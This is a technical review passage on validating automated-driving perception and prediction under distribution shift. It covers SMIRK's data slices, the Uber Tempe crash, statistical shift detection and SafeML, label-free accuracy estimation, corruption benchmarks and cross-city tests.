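To balance their data, Borg and colleagues had to choose a reference population. People under 20 make up 23% of Sweden's population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those killed. Borg and colleagues roughly matched the share among deaths, with 12.5% children, and then raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias. This is a reasonable choice for a braking system, but an engineer would have to reweight the average score over these data to estimate performance on Swedish roads.

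Borg and colleagues split their datasets by person, which is stricter than usual. They trained the detector on three of the eight people and kept two for internal testing. A separate team then verified it on the other three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. This prevents the detector from scoring well by memorising individual people. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, so they provide little evidence about how performance varies with appearance.

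### SMIRK's results

SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, checks the detection. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake. This is meant to prevent braking for "ghosts", because a driver can't counteract a sudden emergency stop.

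SMIRK needed the filter to meet its limit on false detections. Without it, the detector produced false positives in 0.21% of verification images within 80 metres, against a limit of 0.1%. The filter reduced this to 0.015% and rejected every shape. It also rejected real pedestrians, which becomes clear when the results are broken down by slice:

| Slice of the verification data | Pedestrians found without the filter | Pedestrians found with the filter |
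|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Within 50 metres | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Women | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Men | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Children | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range SMIRK has to cover. The result for men is more worrying. The construction worker is the only man in the verification data, and the filter raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600.

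SMIRK is allowed to miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and its overall rate was 3.2%. The filter added 2,546 misses for the construction worker, all within 50 metres. Each person appears in the same scenarios, so the worker should account for about a third of the published total of 92,592 images at that distance, or roughly 31,000. The added misses alone are about 8% of those images. SMIRK therefore meets its limit on average but probably not for construction workers, and neither the distance slice nor the gender slice alone shows this.

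Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly whatever later images show, so a single rejection can matter. The system tests did not expose this weakness. SMIRK braked in all eight tests with the worker (four scenarios, each with a slightly varied copy), but eight successes rule out only failure rates above 31%.

SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. Borg and colleagues selected these scenarios from 2,430 combinations by pairwise testing, and they report complete pairwise coverage. However, the six pedestrian appearances and five directions of movement form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. The published list covers 21. The only scenario with a pedestrian moving straight towards the car ended in a collision at almost full speed.

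Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it, so the detector encountered very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and switched off the filter for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, but say that data management and deployment would have to change the most.

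### The domain a network has learned

The construction worker was inside the written ODD, in perfect light, and the filter still flagged the worker as unfamiliar. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such mismatches are fundamental, because people describe a domain by its roads, weather and road users, while a network's domain depends on patterns in arrays of numbers. Fog that is hard for a person may be easy for a network. In their example of the reverse, a detector from the same family as SMIRK's labelled street art on a building as a bus.

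They conclude that relying too heavily on the human description leads to false confidence. Engineers should instead examine the trained network to find out where it actually works, design safeguards for the gaps, and retrain it only if a gap is dangerous and there is no better way to deal with it.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is only a proposal, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and do so again whenever retraining changes that representation substantially. Their process also starts from a human-written ODD, because developers need one to design the network. In practice, slices are a crude version of what they propose. They show where the network's domain differs from the written one, but only for conditions that someone thought to define a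 slice for.

### The Tempe crash

Ryan and McDermid also cite the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test vehicle with Uber's developmental automated driving system struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had done.

Uber limited testing in Tempe to mapped, non-highway routes at speeds up to 45 mph. It excluded heavy rain and snow but allowed driving at night. The crash happened within all these limits, on a dry, lit road that the test fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

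The system classified each object it detected and assigned it a likely goal. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It gave no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The system could use their observed movement to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

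The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no track from which to predict her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along that lane |
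| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash, but the system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it. Uber had designed the system to rely on the human operator and to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator had been looking down while a television show streamed on a phone, and steered only 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

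The Tempe crash only partly supports Ryan and McDermid's argument. The unstable classification may well reflect a gap between the written domain and the learned one. But the missing crossing goal and the discarded track were design decisions that a person could have found by reading the specification. Uber also knew that pedestrians jaywalk. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

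After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians and made the system keep an object's track when it reclassifies the object. In Uber's own simulation, the later software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation also included other changes, so it does not isolate the effect of these two.

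### Signs of a poor specification

A reviewer can find many weaknesses before any test drive, by comparing documents that different teams wrote:

- The ODD uses words such as "light rain" or "normal traffic" without units, or leaves out an attribute without saying whether the system must handle it.
- Operator training, incident logs or accident statistics mention a hazard that has no counterpart in the software requirements.
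- The ODD describes road users but not what they may do, such as cross away from a crosswalk, walk in the road or push a bicycle.
- The data do not contain what the data requirements ask for. SMIRK's require pedestrians who stand still, but the published recording scripts use only speeds from 1 to 4 m/s.
- The test report uses a looser limit than the requirement. SMIRK's detector may miss a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive images in at most 1% of such sequences. The report accepts 3%, and the measured rate with the filter was 2.3%.
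- The report gives results by distance and by type of pedestrian, but not for the two together.
- Coverage is complete, but nobody has added an attribute to the list since road testing began.

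## Measuring the distance between training data and operating data

A written ODD lists the conditions engineers should expect. To measure how far conditions on the road differ from their development data, they can record some driving there and compare the two datasets, neither of which needs labels. A two-sample test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both datasets came from the same distribution. Such tests compare whole datasets, and scoring single inputs during driving is a separate task.

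### Four ways to compare two datasets

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test examines one feature at a time, such as the average brightness of a frame. F_P(z) is the share of development frames with a value of at most z, and F_Q(z) is the same share for road frames. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

If 80% of development frames but only 55% of road frames fall below some brightness, D is at least 0.25. With 200 independent frames in each set, chance alone produces a D above 0.14 about 5% of the time. An engineer who tests 512 features has 512 opportunities for a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, which raises the threshold for each to about 0.22.

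The Wasserstein distance for a single feature is the area between the same two curves:

W = ∫ |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)| dz

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the minimum average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, W keeps growing after the distributions stop overlapping. Suppose a feature's values lie between 0 and 1 in the development data. If every value is 2 higher on the road, D is 1 and W is 2. If every value is 20 higher, D is still 1 but W is 20. W depends on the feature's units, so engineers have to rescale features before comparing their W values.

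Single-feature tests can miss a change in combinations. If low sun and wet roads each appear in 20% of frames in both sets, but appear together only on the road, neither feature's own distribution has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors, using a similarity k that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ from the development data and y and y′ from the road:

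MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the training and operating frames come from the same distribution, frames in each set resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the measured distance is close to zero. To calculate a p-value, engineers repeatedly shuffle all the frames into two random groups and count how often the distance between the groups is at least as large as the distance between the original sets.

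The fourth method trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Engineers train it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If the sets are alike, its accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 independent test frames, split equally between the sets, an accuracy of 54% would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. The frames used to train the classifier should come from different drives than the frames used to test it, or it may recognise a street it has already seen.

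### Why engineers compare network features

If a parked car appears slightly further left in an image, thousands of pixel values change even though the scene is the same. Engineers therefore usually run these tests on a trained network's internal values or outputs instead of raw pixels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured the benefit on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, rotated images or removed examples of a class, and counted how often each test detected the change.

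| Test | 50 samples | 200 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 26% | 41% | 54% |
| KS on a classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 22% | 32% | 55% |
| MMD on features from an untrained encoder | 40% | 45% | 61% |
| Classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 11% | 28% | 51% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on class probabilities did best overall, and it is convenient because any existing classifier outputs those probabilities. A classifier trained to distinguish the new data from the old needs more data, but it also identifies the images most typical of the new set, so an engineer can see what has changed.

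Features can also hide a shift, because a network maps many different images to the same output. Rabanser and colleagues consider this unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately. It deserves more concern in driving, where a detector that has never learned to detect electric scooters may produce nearly the same features for a scooter as for an empty road.

### SafeML

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to use statistical distance to decide whether to trust a classifier in operation. Engineers first store the distribution of each feature for each class in the training data. In operation, the software collects a buffer of inputs, groups them by the class the network assigns, and measures their distance from the stored distributions. The system continues if the distance is small, and a person or another system takes over if it is large. If the distance is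 in between, the software can collect more data.

An early result on artificial data showed that accuracy estimates based on the KS distance can be too high. For one linear classifier, the KS distance suggested an accuracy of 77%, but the true accuracy averaged 59% and was 51% in the worst of ten trials.

In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues extended the method to German traffic signs. They compared images pixel by pixel and used resampling to discard differences that chance could explain. The Wasserstein distance gave the best accuracy estimate for three of the five safety-relevant signs they compared. They chose a buffer of 15 images and left its size and the threshold to expert judgement. They warned that a buffer may react too slowly to a sudden shift.

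In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues replaced judgement with a procedure for choosing the sample size and threshold. They chose the sample size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. They based the initial threshold on how far misclassified test examples lay from the training data, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and compared correct alarms with false ones.

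They tried this in the driving simulator CARLA, on a classifier that labels driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. The average Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance from the training data was 0.083 for misclassified examples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. The power analysis gave a sample size of 91, which they increased to 120 frames, or four seconds of driving. With that sample size, most distance measures worked well for moderate drivers, but the balance of correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous ones.

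These results look better than they are for several reasons. Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as good if at least 80% of its frames were right and as bad only if every frame was wrong, so the results do not cover batches in which half the frames were wrong. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres while the buffer fills. The 120 consecutive frames carry much less information than the 120 independent samples that power analysis assumes.

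On traffic signs, their network made too few mistakes to test the method, so they left one class of sign out of its training. Distance then separated right from wrong answers completely, but most of the wrong answers were signs of the missing class. The thresholds from that experiment did not carry over to bad weather. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, applied them to signs with artificial fog and frost. One measure, Cramér–von Mises, raised no alarms and missed all 104 bad batches, while the Wasserstein distance raised 353 false alarms. After retuning, every measure still missed at least 100 bad batches. (Some of the published counts do not add up, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

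The 2023 study instead proposes a continuous uncertainty score, fitted to batches with a rising share of misclassified images. At a comparable setting, the score missed between 15 and 29 bad batches, depending on the measure. However, the researchers had also fitted the score on fog and frost, which made the test easier.

In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist found that distance was related to accuracy across 23 object classes in nuImages, a dataset of real driving images. Accuracy averaged 91%. Barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and an unusually large distance, which the researchers attribute to the variety of barriers in the class. But they drew the test images at random from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment shows which classes are varied or difficult and does not test a new city or season. They set no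 threshold, and their software was too slow to run in a moving car. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, but still calls tuning the threshold a challenge.

### A safe limit from a game engine

In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez tried to derive a limit of safe operation from distance. They trained networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, then brightened or darkened recorded frames by up to 120 units on the 255-unit pixel scale. The steering still followed the reference at 40 units, was borderline at 80 and failed at 120. They took 40 units as safe and measured the distance at that shift by the overlap between the brightness histograms of the altered and original frames, which was about 0.40, where 1 means identical. Their rule is to accept the network's steering if a new frame's histogram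 overlaps by more than 0.40 with that of a random training frame, and otherwise to hand control to a person.

Applied to the paper's published table of 20 frame pairs, the rule rejects all 40 comparisons at a shift of 80 units, as intended. It also rejects at least 14 of the 40 at a shift of 40 units, which the paper classifies as safe, because two ordinary frames from the same track can differ considerably. A car using this rule would often hand over control unnecessarily.

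The rule can also miss a dangerous change, because a histogram does not record where the pixels are. A mirrored image of a bend has the same histogram as the original but requires the opposite steering. Sikar and Garcez recorded their car driving clockwise, so driving the track the other way would be a realistic version of this problem. The limit of 0.40 is therefore evidence about brightness, for these networks in this simulator. It is not evidence that the car would have stayed on the road, because Sikar and Garcez scored the steering on recorded frames.

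### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers usually want to know how many errors a shift will cause, and two methods estimate this from unlabelled road data. Average thresholded confidence, which *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced, uses the network's own confidence:

1. On labelled validation data, find the confidence threshold t for which the share of inputs below t equals the error rate.
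2. On the new data, count the share of inputs below t and take it as the estimated error rate.

If a network is wrong on 500 of 10,000 validation images, the threshold t is chosen so that the network's confidence is below t on 500 of the 10,000. If its confidence is below t on 1,200 of 10,000 images from a new city, the estimated accuracy there is 88%.

The method assumes that the share of inputs below t still matches the error rate after the shift. This held well for new versions of the ImageNet photo collection, where the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. The estimates were off by an average of 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes, such as a new kind of vehicle in the class "vehicle". This weakness matters for driving because new subtypes are common on the road.

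The second method compares many networks with each other. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on the original data and on shifted data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points for all pairs often lay on a straight line, and the networks' accuracies lay on almost the same line. Engineers can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to predict accuracy:

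Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For small photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear images, this gives a predicted accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.4%.

Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two percentage points where the agreement points form a line. On tissue scans and wildlife photographs, the agreement points did not form a line, and neither did the accuracies clearly. The absence of a line therefore warns that the estimate may be unreliable, a warning that confidence alone doesn't provide. However, the link between the two lines is an observation about neural networks, and there is no proof that it holds for the next shift. For example, networks trained on the same outdated traffic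 rule could agree with each other and all be wrong.

Both methods are also far too coarse to check a limit of one miss in 10,000. They are more useful for deciding which city or season to label first.

### Why distance is not risk

A large shift can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects seen from one side (0° to 175°) and evaluated it on photographs of the same objects from the other side (180° to 355°). Their shift-detection tests clearly picked up the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

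A small shift can be dangerous. In the earlier example, low sun on a wet road rose from 0.1% of test miles to 1% of operating miles, and the failure rate rose five and a half times. Only 0.9% of the probability moved, so the KS distance cannot exceed 0.009 on any feature. Even on a feature that isolates the condition perfectly, detecting that gap with a KS test would take about 46,000 independent samples from each set. Engineers who know the condition need far fewer samples if they count how often it occurs, since 1,000 independent samples would contain about one case in the test data and ten in the operating data. Without that knowledge, they have little chance of noticing the shift. Rabanser and colleagues found that with 1,000 samples, even their best test detected only 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images.

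They suggest telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by labeling only the images that the trained classifier most confidently assigns to the new set, then checking the driving network's answers on those images. In their experiments, this took between a hundredth and a thousandth of the labels needed for the whole sample.

### Justifying a threshold

A p-value of 5% is a poor reason to stop a vehicle, because with enough data almost any difference becomes significant. Even the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits failed the test of Rabanser and colleagues, apparently because people had drawn the sixes at slightly different angles. A threshold should instead follow from the risk that remains when the alarm stays silent. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a formula that helps:

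p(unsafe) ≤ p(failure in scope) × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_out is the probability that the function runs undetected outside its intended scope, for example when a stop-sign detector built for Germany crosses into France. The formula counts every such use as a failure, which is a cautious assumption. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 encounters, and testing supports a failure rate of half that within scope. That leaves about one in 20,000 for undetected use out of scope. If 1% of encounters are out of scope, the alarm has to catch 99.5% of them. An alarm that caught 90% would leave p_out at one in 1,000, ten times the limit.

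Engineers then need labelled examples of several kinds of shift to show that the threshold achieves this, and they should keep some kinds out of the tuning, for the reason shown by the fog and frost results. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines the same problem for lidar, including whether a threshold chosen on nearby cars can be kept for distant ones. One method it discusses makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution but does require the recorded frames to be independent draws from a single distribution.

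Engineers can often detect a bad threshold by comparing two ordinary weeks of driving on the same streets. If the alarm goes off, it is reacting to normal variation, and drivers or fleet operators will learn to ignore it. The alarm should go off, however, on recordings where the network is known to fail. An alarm rate that changes when engineers double the buffer, although the road has not changed, also suggests a bad threshold. The most direct check is to label a random sample from each side of the threshold. If the network makes as many errors below the threshold as above it, the threshold does not separate safe from unsafe operation.

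## Testing perception and prediction on shifted data

Unlabelled recordings can show that a new city differs from the development data, but engineers need labels to find out how often a detector misses pedestrians there. In a shift test, they run a trained network with frozen parameters on a matched test set from the training distribution and on a shifted test set that differs in a known condition. They score the network's outputs on both sets the same way and report the drop in score.

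When a detector scores lower on shifted data, part of the drop may occur because the new data is harder for any detector. Suppose a detector trained in Boston scores 70% in Boston and 45% in Singapore. If another detector, trained on an equal amount of Singapore data, scores 60% in Singapore, the harder streets account for about 10 of the 25 points and the shift for the other 15.

Engineers can get shifted data in three ways:

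| Source | How engineers get it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | Software adds fog, noise or blur to recorded data | The scene and its labels stay the same | The result may not resemble the real condition |
| Naturally different recordings | A car records in another city, season or weather | The sensor data are real | Many things change at once, and labels are expensive |
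| Held-out rare cases | Engineers remove unusual scenes from the training data and test on them | The data are real and already recorded | The test covers only events that someone has recorded |

### Artificial corruptions

KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are corrupted versions of the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. They use 27 types of corruption, each at five severities, applied only to the validation data. The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

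In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector, RoboDistill, with earlier ones on nuScenes-C, including the camera-based BEVFormer and the lidar-based CenterPoint. Those two are several years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. RoboDistill uses both sensors and builds on the Segment Anything Model, a foundation model pretrained on 11 million images.

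| mAP on nuScenes-C | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 41.7% | 5.7% | 25.0% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| CenterPoint | 59.3% | 55.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 54.2% |
| RoboDistill (large) | 70.5% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.0% | 68.6% |

RoboDistill loses at most 2.5 points in any of these conditions. However, Song and colleagues pretrained its image encoder on driving images with the benchmark's own corruption types. On KITTI-C, a version without this pretraining fell from 87.0% on clean data to 56.8% in rain, while the full version fell only from 88.1% to 86.8%. The pretraining also exposed the encoder to driving images in general, but that would hardly explain a gain of 30 points in rain and only one point on clean data. On nuScenes-C, the gain in rain was only 2.6 points. The scores are good evidence that RoboDistill can handle the listed corruptions, but much weaker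 evidence that it can handle other conditions.

The severity levels are also hard to relate to an ODD. As Song and colleagues note, nobody has calibrated them in physical units such as snowfall or visibility, so an engineer cannot tell whether level 3 rain is within a limit of 5 mm/h. Spraying water on a test track only partly solves this. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) notes that testers usually describe such rain by its nominal intensity or a measurement at a single point, so the results are hard to map to real rain. It proposes evaluating whole paths through the artificial rain, with a correction based on the number and strength of lidar returns from a target.

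### Vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can answer questions about a scene from images and text. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Of these, DriveFusionQA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo are specialised for driving. The table gives the models' accuracy on questions about nuScenes scenes, such as what objects are present and how many.

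| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Blurred patches on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

Glare worsened the performance of three of the models more than any other condition did. Qwen's accuracy fell by 12.6 points, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. A system that relied on Qwen's confidence to decide when to slow down would have had little warning of the drop in accuracy.

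DriveFusionQA scored slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones, which should make a reviewer suspicious. On questions from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 points under any corruption. A model can get such stable scores by ignoring the image. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a question set in which about 78.6% of the answers are "going straight", so a model that always gives this answer gets the same score in any weather. A useful control is to ask the same questions without the image, because if the score barely changes, the test measures little about vision. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) includes this control as one of its 17 test settings.

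Models that plan a path instead of answering questions are harder to fool in this way. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that planners based on vision-language models withstood most sensor corruptions better than other planners, but that their robustness was still inadequate.

### Real weather and other cities

To test networks in real adverse weather, researchers often train them on Cityscapes and test them on ACDC, a set of street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They also use BDD100K and Mapillary, which are larger and more varied. The task is usually segmentation, in which the network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The average of these scores over all classes is the mean intersection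 over union (mIoU).

Foundation models have raised these scores considerably. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, lists results for networks trained only on images from the video game GTA5 and tested on segmenting real streets in Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. The older method DIRL averaged 40.6%, and a method built on the foundation model DINOv2 averaged 66.1%. A general model without further training does less well, especially in bad conditions such as those in the ACDC dataset. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026), one such model, ProxyCLIP, scored 40.0% on Mapillary, 38.2% on BDD100K and 31.0% on ACDC.

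ACDC's validation set is small for drawing conclusions about one kind of weather. According to *Causal-Tune* (2025), it has 406 images across all four conditions, or roughly 100 each.

Cross-city tests exclude a whole location from the training data and then test the model there. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes such a test of SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, after training only on the Boston part of nuScenes. The researchers compared its planned path with the recorded one in Boston and in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left instead of the right.

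| Test area | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The position error roughly doubled. The collision rate rose at least tenfold, but the whole nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes, so the Boston figure is based on very few events. Queenstown and One-North have almost the same position error but very different collision rates, which suggests that position error is a poor guide to danger.

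The researchers then let the network adapt to each district during the test, which removed between 10% and 36% of the added position error. The adapted network differs from the frozen one that engineers tested in Boston, so they would also have to verify the adaptation procedure.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same planner and cities. *RoCA* (2025) reports a baseline error of 0.544 m for SparseDrive on the transfer from Boston to Singapore, about half the figures in the table. Differences in training and in how researchers average the error can easily produce such a gap. An engineer should therefore compare a score on shifted data only with a matched score from the same experiment.

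Data volume can also distort a cross-city comparison. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from Singapore and tested them on data from Boston. Singapore supplies only 12,435 of the 28,130 training samples in nuScenes, so a comparison with a network trained on both cities mixes the effect of a new city with the effect of having less than half the training data. Their Singapore-trained detector reached 10.2% mAP in Boston, and pretraining on artificial images in the style of Boston raised this to 13.1%. The image generator had used unlabelled video from Boston, so the gain applies to a city that the developer has already filmed.

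### Trajectory prediction in new places

A prediction network usually receives tracked objects and a map, so fog affects it only indirectly. It is more sensitive to how people drive. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 600,000 ten-second scenes from six locations to test this. The paper's scores are now outdated, but researchers still use the dataset, most recently in *Forecasting the Past*.

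Malinin and colleagues trained networks on data from Moscow in dry weather and tested them on data from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor that could include rain and snow. The networks proposed up to five paths for each vehicle over the next five seconds. For a group of five networks trained by behaviour cloning, the average error of the best path rose from 0.78 m in Moscow to 1.01 m in the new cities, a 30% increase. The error at the end of the five seconds rose by 39%.

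Scoring only the best of five paths understates the networks' error, because on the road the best path can be identified only afterwards. When Malinin and colleagues weighted the paths by the networks' confidence, the average error rose from 1.03 m to 1.30 m. The networks' uncertainty was almost useless for recognising the new cities. It was higher for a shifted scene than for a Moscow scene 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

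The size of the drop also depends on which new places the researchers choose. On their development data, from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, the error of the best path rose by only 16%. Location and weather changed together in both tests, so a team that wants to know which of the two to work on would have to report results for dry scenes from the new cities separately.

### Held-out risky scenes

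In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) created a distribution shift within a single dataset by holding out its riskiest scenes for testing. They scored the risk of about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset using measures such as the time left before a collision. A dangerous situation can look safe in a recording if a good driver brakes early, so they also calculated what would have happened if each road user had continued along the lane at constant speed. They trained and validated on the lower-scoring 80% of scenes and tested on the top 20%.

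| MTR, a prediction network | Ordinary scenes | Risky scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 0.72 m | 0.74 m |
| Final position error | 1.59 m | 1.59 m |
| Collisions per predicted path | 0.044 | 0.100 |

In risky scenes, the predicted paths ran into other road users more than twice as often as in ordinary ones, a harm that a team looking only at position error would have missed. A collision here means that a predicted path overlaps the recorded movement of another road user. Even the real paths produce a few overlaps, because the calculation simplifies shapes. After subtracting this background rate (0.005 in ordinary scenes and 0.017 in risky ones), the collision rate still rises from 0.039 to 0.083.

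Risky scenes are crowded and would be difficult for any network, so that difficulty probably causes some of this rise. To separate its effect from that of the distribution shift, an engineer could train the same network on a random sample of all scenes and test it on similar risky ones. Stoler and colleagues found the same collision rate, about 0.06, in validation and testing with a random split, but that rate is an average over all scenes and does not show how the network performs on risky ones.

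Giving risky scenes more weight in training and penalising predicted collisions reduced collisions in those scenes by 14%, while the average position error there rose from 0.74 m to 0.89 m. A developer who selects networks by position error would therefore have rejected the one with fewer collisions.

### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

If a network's score in artificial fog predicted its score in real fog, developers could record and label much less data. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using many segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes. They scored each network on ACDC and on Cityscapes-C, which applies 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images, then calculated the correlation between the two scores across networks.

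| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for recording in the wild. The rows for fog and night are evidence against applying this conclusion to a single condition. The correlation for fog is 0.349, so scores in artificial fog account for only 12% (0.349²) of the variation in scores in real fog. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

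The weak result may be partly due to the formula for artificial fog. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that corruption benchmarks apply fog as an image transformation, while physical models account for depth, scene geometry and light. Mammen and colleagues' artificial fog mixes each image with a patchy white layer and keeps between 20% and 60% of the original contrast, whatever the distance. Real fog with a visibility of 100 metres leaves about 74% of the contrast at 10 metres and 9% at 80 metres. The artificial fog therefore removes too much contrast from a nearby kerb and too little from a distant pedestrian.

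Correlation also describes only how networks compare with each other. If every network scored 20 points lower in real fog than in artificial fog, the correlation would be perfect and each estimate would still be 20 points too high. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded snow and fog around Beijing, trained detectors on clear-weather data, and tested them on the real recordings and on artificially corrupted ones. The camera detector SMOKE had an average precision for cars of 7.9% in real fog, but 23% to 31% on images with fog added by three different methods. In light snow the artificial scores (22% to 31%) were close to the real one (25%), but in moderate snow they were again too high.

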